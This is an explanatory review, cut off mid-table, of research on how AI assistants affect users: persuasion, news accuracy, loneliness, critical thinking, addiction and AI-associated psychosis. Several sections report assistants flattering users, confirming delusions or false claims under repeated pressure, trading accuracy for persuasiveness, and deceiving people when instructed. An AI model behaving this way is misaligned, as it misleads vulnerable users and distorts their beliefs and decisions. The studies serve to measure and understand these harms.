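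These experiments show what a model can do when instructed to deceive, so they aren't evidence that assistants ordinarily behave this way. Most users who ask about chemtrails will get a truthful answer. The finding matters most for people who rely on an assistant without knowing who wrote its instructions.

### Shifts in opinion

When an assistant changes someone's view of immigration, researchers can ask whether the person noticed the influence and whether the assistant's claims were accurate, even though they can't mark the new view right or wrong.

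In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

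A model pushed to produce more claims may run out of accurate ones and start using false ones, so this finding doesn't mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than facts. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o debunked about as well when it had to be accurate, which supports this reading. An answer full of specific facts looks well informed, but it may be the kind that users most need to check.

An assistant can influence people's opinions even when they don't ask for its views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and they were more likely to favour that side both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty, and warning people about the bias didn't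 prevent these shifts. People who accept a suggested ending to a sentence may think they are only saving time, unlike readers of a newspaper editorial, who know that its writer is trying to persuade them.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that talking about a political issue with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them made their views more moderate. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more. Their views shifted mainly because it chose one-sided facts, and they enjoyed it mainly because it validated them. A company could therefore make its assistant less flattering without making its choice of facts more balanced.

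An opinion can become more extreme without becoming less accurate, as when someone moves from mild to firm support for vaccination. The rise in certainty is harder to defend. If the chatbot would have given equally good reasons for the opposite view, its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

Whether people who get their news from an assistant end up misinformed depends partly on how often it makes mistakes. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

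The 45% that people usually quote would include an answer that gives the right election result but credits the wrong newspaper. The 20% of answers with major inaccuracies is more relevant to what readers end up believing, and it is still high. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone who asked five news questions a week would get at least one major inaccuracy in about two weeks out of three. The audit tested assistants in mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the error rates of current ones.

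It also examined the answers, not their effect on readers, who might ignore a mistake or have read something worse elsewhere. An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), which Trattner cites, measured that effect. Fact-checks from a language model did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model labelled them as uncertain.

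Assistants can make further errors over the course of a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user kept insisting on the same falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. An audit that asks each question once would miss these errors, and people who already believe the false claim and keep repeating it are the most likely to encounter them.

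## Records of real conversations and published writing

In most experiments, researchers choose what people ask an assistant, and little depends on the answer. Records of real conversations show people deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine. They also capture events too rare for a trial. If something happens in one conversation in 1,300, a study of 1,000 conversations has a 46% chance of missing it, while a study of 1.5 million should find more than a thousand cases.

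A conversation record ends when the user closes the chat. If a user asked whether to leave her marriage, the record doesn't show whether she left, what her sister advised, or what she would have done without the assistant.

### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

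- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions conflict with their values.

Anthropic gives the example of someone wondering whether to quit her job. Claude might wrongly convince her that she is unsuited to other work. It might lead her to put salary above the creative work she cares about. Or it might draft a cover letter that hides her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

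Under this definition, losing a skill doesn't by itself disempower someone. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Taking advice doesn't disempower someone either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the person's values. A student who has forgotten how to write an essay could therefore be badly over-reliant without being disempowered, and someone who acts on a single false answer is disempowered even if she never uses Claude again.

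To protect users' privacy, the researchers had software read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were barely relevant to the question, such as most coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

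A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, or whether her husband really is manipulative. The ratings therefore measure the *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes her understanding of her own health. The doctor could lead her astray, whether or not that ever happens. A severe rating for beliefs means that Claude did something like confirm a delusion or invent information. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

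| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. (The figure for relationships is nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart.) The rate was below 1% in software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations. Part of this difference comes from how potential is defined, since people rarely ask for moral judgements while fixing code.

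The overall rate therefore depends on what people use an assistant for. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. A service used less for coding and more for discussing relationships could well have more such conversations.

Opus's ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a program that rated every conversation as mild would fail only on those that people rated severe.

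Anthropic was also studying its own product. Sharma and McCain worked there, and Claude Opus rated conversations that people had mostly had with another Claude model. If Anthropic trained both models to be agreeable in the same way, Opus might not rate that agreeableness as a fault. Outsiders can't check the ratings against the transcripts, which are private. However, the findings are unflattering to the company, and the team published its rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own records.

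### Messages that users regretted

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 0.018% of all those studied, or roughly 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. In one group of about 50, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Some of the messages led to rejection or made a quarrel worse, and many people immediately regretted sending them. The summary of this group includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but the software writes these as illustrations and they may not be anyone's exact words.

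People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study doesn't compare AI-written messages with those. The complaint that a message felt inauthentic is more specific to AI, because someone who wrote an angry text alone may regret sending it but can't easily say it wasn't hers.

Signs of distorted beliefs were more common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. One group of about 50 included people who had come to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the beliefs.

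Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people who regret taking Claude's advice never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could inflate the figures. Opus classified 13,172 conversations as having moderate or severe potential to distort actions. If it wrongly flagged signs of actual harm in 1% of these, the errors would account for about half of the 270.

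In most of the conversations that Opus flagged, users had asked for the judgement or script that Claude gave them, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and few objected to the answer. When the conversation concerned the user's beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, much as Chandra's simulated user drifted from the truth. This growth may partly reflect how the conversations were selected, because Opus picked them out for distortion and was presumably less likely to flag one that started badly and then improved.

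Users who seemed distressed, attached to Claude or unable to manage without it were more likely to have conversations with the potential to disempower them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Among the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. A single transcript can't show whether they turned to Claude because they had nobody else or lost that support by neglecting other people in favour of Claude.

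### Why users approved, and why the rate rose

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe disempowering potential. The pattern held within each subject, so it can't be fully explained by users rating conversations about relationships more highly than those about code.

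This fits Cheng's finding that people prefer sycophantic replies. The researchers suggest that what pleases users in the moment may conflict with their longer-term interests, but also that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that challenged her.

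Approval ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Opus identified such cases partly from expressions of regret, which makes the lower ratings less informative. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving above-average ratings.

To see whether Anthropic's training encourages disempowering answers, the team tested a preference model, which is software that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 prompts, and the team kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then generated 32 replies to each and let the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

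Among the rated interactions, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise unfolded over several months, whereas new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. Conversations about relationships and other high-risk subjects also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased within those subjects too.

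Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the share of disempowering conversations by themselves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about technical failures. If a better model halves the complaints, the 20 become 2.7% of the total instead of 2%, although nobody is using Claude differently. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know how much each explanation contributed.

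### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name. As in the Claude study, software analysed the conversations and the company was studying its own product, though OpenAI worked with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. The team compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

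The heavy users' conversations contained more emotional signs, in some cases more than twice as many. But the majority of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English showed most of the signs rarely or never, while a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would not show this small group, and a trial with a few hundred participants might include none of them.

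The study also shows how records can be misread. In a sample of nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice more often. The trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional with ChatGPT.

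Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but they became more common for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or an event in those users' lives, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

### Psychosis, suicidal planning and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for the most serious cases:

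| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.05% of messages also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time was 1.2 million people. At the same rate, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1.8 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week. But the rate may have changed, because both ChatGPT and its users have changed in the past year.

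The original estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and because these events are so rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users its software flags. If two-thirds of those flags are false alarms and the software misses nobody, the true figure is 600,000 people. If every flag is correct but the software finds only half of the people at risk, the true figure is 3.6 million. Some people also appear in more than one row of the table, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

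These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. As Platformer points out, nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any service with a billion users will have many who are in crisis. Some may come to ChatGPT because they are suicidal and get useful help. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without it.

### Is writing becoming more alike?

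Concern that AI is making published writing more uniform comes in large part from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some people wrote short stories by themselves and others first received ideas from an AI. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the AI's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

Researchers usually measure this similarity with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its position in an abstract space. The cosine of the angle between two texts is 1 if they lie in the same direction from the origin, and should be close to 0 if they are unrelated. A collection's uniformity is then

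H = (sum of the cosines for all pairs of texts) / (number of pairs)

Several researchers have tracked writing on websites over time to see whether it has converged since ChatGPT appeared. Fengming Liu, for example, reported in 2026 that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on a similar forum had changed far less.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this result came mostly from the length of the comments. With the encoder Liu used, even randomly paired comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Cutting 20,000 long comments from 150 words to 10 lowered H from 0.968 to 0.904, a change eight times as large as the one Liu reported.

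Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. As a result, H fell for three years and then levelled off. The original analysis assumed that H would keep falling, so the levelling off looked like a rise.

To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant.

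The same thing happened with 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two technical sites, H jumped after ChatGPT's release. But answers there had also become longer, and random answers of the same lengths produced an even larger jump.

Doshi and Hauser's finding held up better. When Liu and Shu re-analysed the 293 stories with three encoders, stories by people who had seen one AI idea were still more alike, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. Those stories were also 10 to 17% longer. With the encoder from Liu's original Reddit study, adjusting for length reduced the effect to 0.21, which could be chance (p = 0.06). A common statistical correction reversed the effect, though Liu and Shu argue convincingly that the correction is at fault.

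On the best current evidence, therefore, AI ideas made stories more alike in an experiment, but the apparent convergence on these websites was an illusion. AI may still have had an effect there, because Liu and Shu didn't measure how many comments people had written with AI. If there were few, even a strong effect on them would barely change the average. Liu and Shu also found that the two political sides' comments grew much more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so convergence can have other causes.

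They also reviewed 31 studies that measure uniformity in this way and judged ten to be at moderate or high risk of the same kind of error, including six of the twelve that compared different periods. Kosmyna's essay experiment was among the ten, which is another reason to be cautious about its results.

Some evidence suggests that research abstracts are becoming more uniform. They often contain traces of the author's native language, such as a habitual word order, but *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that these traces have become weaker since language models came into use. The traces weakened further when the researchers had an AI rewrite the abstracts, but this probably exaggerates the effect in practice, since few scientists have a model rewrite everything. Scientists whose English used to count against them with reviewers may welcome the change.

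A loss of variety in ideas would be more serious than a loss of variety in style. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay. But according to the same paper, most such research compares purely human text with purely AI text, whereas a student who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her own essay may end up with smoother sentences and the same ideas.

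## Surveys, panels and interviews

Surveys and interviews can fill some of the gaps in chat records, because researchers can ask people months later how lonely they feel or why they trusted an answer. But both methods rely on self-reports, and several well-known findings about AI and critical thinking establish only how people describe their own habits.

### What a critical-thinking survey measured

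Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. The score came from eight questions on which people rated themselves from 1 to 6, such as how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are of spotting fake news. Gerlich drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people work through realistic problems, but the questionnaire contains no such problems. Because it relies on self-ratings, people who reason poorly but think highly of their own judgement would score well.

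Four of the eight questions are about how people treat information from AI, such as whether they question its assumptions. People who distrust AI probably use it less and question it more. That alone would give frequent users lower scores, even if they reasoned as well as everyone else.

The survey also provides little evidence about assistants in particular. Its examples of AI tools were virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and its questions about cognitive offloading concerned search engines, smartphones and other digital devices. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and 48% of them had a doctorate. Younger people used AI more and scored lower, so age could explain part of the link. The main regression adjusts for education, but the published coefficients don't include one for age.

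### How a mediation analysis can look causal

Gerlich concludes that AI use lowers critical thinking partly by increasing offloading. The evidence is a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much more people offload for each extra point of AI use, and *b* is how critical thinking changes with offloading among people who use AI equally. Gerlich reports a total effect of −0.42, of which −0.17 is direct and −0.25 runs through offloading. Offloading therefore seems to account for about 60% of the link.

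The word "effect" is misleading, because the calculation uses only correlations from a single survey, and the researcher decides which variable comes first. If the causation were reversed, and people who like to think things through offload less and so have less use for AI, the same calculation would still show that offloading "mediates" the link.

Gerlich's correlations show this. The paper reports two conflicting sets for the same three variables and does not explain the difference. The last two rows below apply the standard formula to each set, once in Gerlich's order and once in reverse.

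| | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Share through offloading if AI use comes first | 38% | 57% |
| Share through offloading if critical thinking comes first | 83% | 53% |

The reverse explanation does about as well as the original on one set of numbers and much better on the other. This doesn't make it true, since the size of the share isn't evidence of which way the effect runs. An experiment that assigned people to use AI more or less could show whether AI use changes critical thinking, if it ended with a real test of critical thinking.

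Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants. Some described the order the paper proposes, in which AI use comes first and independent thinking declines afterwards. One said that the more they used AI, the less they felt the need to solve problems alone. But an older participant was "cautious about relying too much on AI" for fear of losing the ability to analyse things independently. In that case, a commitment to careful thinking came first and kept AI use low. Gerlich counts both kinds of remark as support for the survey's result, although the older participant's remark fits the reverse order better.

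Interviews like these can reveal an explanation that the questionnaire missed. They can't show how often that explanation applies, or whether people who feel their thinking has declined are right. The Turkish students who used GPT Base learned less without noticing, and other people may believe their thinking has declined when it hasn't.

Mediation can even produce a harmful "effect" where there is hardly any link to explain. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness*, surveyed 516 Chinese chatbot users once, in December 2024. They concluded that chatbot use contributes to loneliness because users run into misinformation, which upsets them, and being upset makes them lonely. Multiplying the three links in that chain gives

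0.318 × 0.333 × 0.188 = 0.020

so someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would be lonelier by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A similar chain through trust adds 0.009. When Wang and Xu allowed for a direct link between use and loneliness, it was 0.006 (p = 0.90). They also measured use by how long people had been using chatbots in the past year, so someone who had opened DeepSeek once a month for a year would count as a heavier user than someone who had talked to it every night since October.

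### Confidence and effort at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about particular tasks instead of general habits. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells the Copilot assistant. The 319 participants, who used generative AI at work at least once a week, described a total of 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of thinking, such as recalling facts or evaluating quality, had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

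People reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of critical thinking, which would lower the figure from 59% to about 42%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with more critical thinking, and would raise the figure from 59% to about 65%.

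Most people also said AI reduced the effort of thinking. For understanding and organising ideas, 79% of ratings were "less effort" or "much less effort", compared with 55% for evaluating quality. People with more confidence in the AI reported less effort for five of the six kinds of thinking. Those with more confidence in themselves reported more effort for two, applying knowledge and evaluating.

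Reported effort doesn't measure ability. A lawyer who has ChatGPT find the relevant clause in a contract saves effort, but may read the clause as carefully as ever. Effort can even fall as ability rises, because an expert can spot at a glance a mistake that takes a beginner ten minutes to find. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who reported less effort may have done just as much critical thinking with the AI's support, handed the thinking to the AI, done less of it, or confused critical thinking with effort in general. The researchers also had no record of how anyone worked before AI, so people who said a task took less effort were comparing it with a version they remembered or imagined.

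The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may also reflect good sense. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and didn't think critically about the result, because the task was simple and ChatGPT could do it. If people are most confident in AI on the tasks it does best, they are right to check its work on those tasks less. Nobody marked the work, so it is unclear whether they checked too little.

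The participants' written explanations are more informative than the ratings, because they show that people leave answers unchecked for quite different reasons:

| What people mentioned | Number out of 319 |
|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Difficulty getting the AI to improve a poor answer | 72 |
| Not being able to judge the answer | 58 |
| The task being trivial | 55 |
| Not having time | 44 |

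A sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job said there wasn't "much room to ponder over the result". That person might check more if the quota were lower, but someone who can't judge a translation would need to learn the language or ask someone who speaks it. Only the people who trust the AI too much are over-reliant in the usual sense.

The most common reason people gave for thinking critically was to avoid a bad outcome (116 people). For example, a pharmacist double-checked a professional development record because a mistake could have led to suspension. Only 13 people mentioned wanting to improve their skills. The questions were open-ended, so others may have cared about their skills without saying so, but the low number fits the theory that people notice the risk of a bad result more readily than the loss of practice.

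### Which comes first, chatbot use or loneliness

Surveys of AI companionship have found both more and less loneliness among users. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. Among users, however, those who depended on it more emotionally were lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who went to AI companions for emotional support. The results for people with few social ties therefore conflict, perhaps because the two studies covered different ages, countries and products.

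A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to change first, which a single survey can't. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month panel study, found some evidence that loneliness and social chatbot use influence each other. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia reported how isolated they felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, four times at four-month intervals.

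At any one time, between 26% and 30% of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially. That is far more than the 10% of Americans who told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support, probably because Folk and Dunn also counted advice on life decisions and regular social conversation.

In simplified form, researchers separate the two directions with a pair of equations:

isolation in May = a × (isolation in January) + b × (chatbot use in January)

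chatbot use in May = c × (chatbot use in January) + d × (isolation in January)

If two people are equally lonely in January but one uses a chatbot more, *b* is positive when that person tends to be lonelier than the other by May, as one would expect if chatbots make people lonelier. If two people use chatbots equally in January but one is lonelier, *d* is positive when the lonelier person tends to use a chatbot more by May, as one would expect if lonely people turn to chatbots.

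Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected later used chatbots more. Greater use also predicted more isolation four months later, but it didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

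In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the difference arises because the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a chatbot is unlikely to change within months, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

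Even a clear result could be due to a hidden cause. A man whose closest friend gradually stops replying to him might start asking a chatbot in January for advice he would once have asked his friend for, and feel isolated by May. His chatbot use would have risen before his isolation did, but the fading friendship would have caused both. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and relocations, but that wouldn't cover a slow loss like this one. Dropout is another weakness, since only 979 people completed all four surveys.

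Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to go two weeks without AI and found a small fall in loneliness. Because random assignment controls for hidden causes, this result makes it more believable that AI use contributes to loneliness.

Folk and Dunn suspect that AI use displaces human contact, but some social uses may increase it. In an experiment by Maheshka and colleagues, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Preparing with a notebook might have worked too, but the result suggests that not all social use of AI replaces human company. A panel study that combines advice, chat and companionship into one measure could miss a benefit from one and a harm from another.

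Chatbots also can't have caused much of the longer decline in conversation. Pfeifer and Mehl analysed recordings from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a period that ended three years before ChatGPT came out.

### Is heavy use an addiction?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied 334 Reddit entries in which people described being addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. They compared the entries with six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioural addictions: preoccupation with the activity, using it to change mood, needing more of it over time, distress without it, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse after trying to stop. They found three patterns, in which people became absorbed in role-play, treated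 a chatbot as a close friend or partner, or couldn't stop asking it questions. Karen Shen, the first author, says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that the paper is the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction".

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questioned the idea of AI addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in 2026 in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review accepted that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but concluded that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

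The two sides disagree partly about whether symptoms are enough to call use problematic. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed the research on problematic AI use and found that many studies borrow their criteria from gaming, social media or other behavioural addictions. These criteria can fit ordinary use well. A programmer might plan her day around Claude, use it more each month as it improves, and get irritable when it goes down. She would show preoccupation, growing use and distress without it, yet her life might be going very well.

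Sceptics therefore want evidence of serious harm. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is an example of a stricter standard. It requires that people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite the damage, with significant impairment in their lives, normally for at least a year. A one-off questionnaire can't establish most of this. Reddit posts come closer, because some people describe relapses and conflicts, but Shen and colleagues chose posts by people who already suspected an addiction. The posts can show what such people experience, but they can't show how many there are or whether a clinician would agree with them.

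Another disagreement is over whether the chatbot causes the problem. A sceptic would say that someone who stays up until four every night in a role-play with an AI doesn't have a new disorder, since they may be depressed or may have done the same with online games five years ago. To show that AI addiction is distinct, researchers would need to find people whose trouble began with chatbots and eased when they stopped using them and didn't switch to something else.

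Researchers disagree about how much more than fondness the word "attachment" implies. Psychologists usually reserve it for a bond with a particular figure whom a person seeks out when distressed, feels safer with and misses when they are apart. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale in studies of 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, according to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*. A high score shows a strong bond, which could be good for the person. The editorial proposes, as an idea to be tested, that concern should begin when a person repeatedly struggles to adapt to changes in the relationship and their life suffers as a result.

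I think the sceptics are right that nobody has established a new disorder. There is no official diagnosis, and Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, declines to propose one, but suggests that emotional attachment and instant rewards may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people. Even without a diagnosis, a person who loses sleep over a chatbot and has failed several times to give it up has a serious problem. Over-reliance and emotional dependence, as defined earlier, don't require an addiction.

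### Teenagers

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), he told NPR in October 2026 that more than half of the pupils already used chatbots, and that about two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child their age. In a class of 25, that is 8% to 16%.

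A stated preference may not reflect a pupil's habits. A pupil who prefers a chatbot may still spend every break with friends, and one who has just quarrelled with a friend may answer differently a week later. The figures also come from a single state. If they are typical, though, a small but substantial minority of children find an AI more appealing company than their classmates. Prinstein added that pupils were using chatbots for reasons they would not tell their parents or teachers, so surveys of parents will probably miss some of this use.

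Posts by teenagers about Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, give some idea of those reasons. According to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, about a quarter of the Reddit posts that researchers analysed suggested the writer used the app for emotional or psychological support, such as coping with distress or loneliness. Just over 5% mentioned brainstorming, creative activities or entertainment. Forum posts are a poor guide to how common such use is among teenagers in general.

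The researchers also concluded that use that began as harmless or even helpful could become an attachment as hard to break as an addiction. As with Shen's posts, nobody examined the writers or followed them over time. A panel could show whether children who prefer an AI were already struggling with their classmates, if it began before the children got access to chatbots and asked them and their friends the same questions every few months.

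## Case reports of delusion, crisis and loss

Evidence on the most serious harms comes mainly from psychiatrists' reports on single patients, hospital records and lawsuits, because surveys are unlikely to reach people while they are losing touch with reality. These sources can show what happened and in what order, but not how often it happens or whether it would have happened without a chatbot.

### What clinicians mean by "AI psychosis"

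Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually involving hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because the conversations feel realistic. Journalists began to report such cases in 2025, and "AI psychosis" became the popular name for them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, uses the more cautious term "AI-associated psychosis" for reports of symptoms, particularly delusions, that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot.

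"AI psychosis" is not an official diagnosis. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, based on 97 responses from early 2026, reports that most experts reject it as a diagnostic category but take the underlying concerns seriously. Objections to the label include that it implies a cause nobody has established and that it covers very different patients. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He thinks any case involving AI now gets the label, which makes it harder to recognize the few people whose illness a chatbot may really have triggered.

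### What patients' records show

Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, up to June 2025, for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Eleven of these had delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example for company or to understand their symptoms. Nobody had asked the patients systematically about chatbots, so the counts don't measure how common either experience is.

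Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis, and sorted them using four roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed:

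| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
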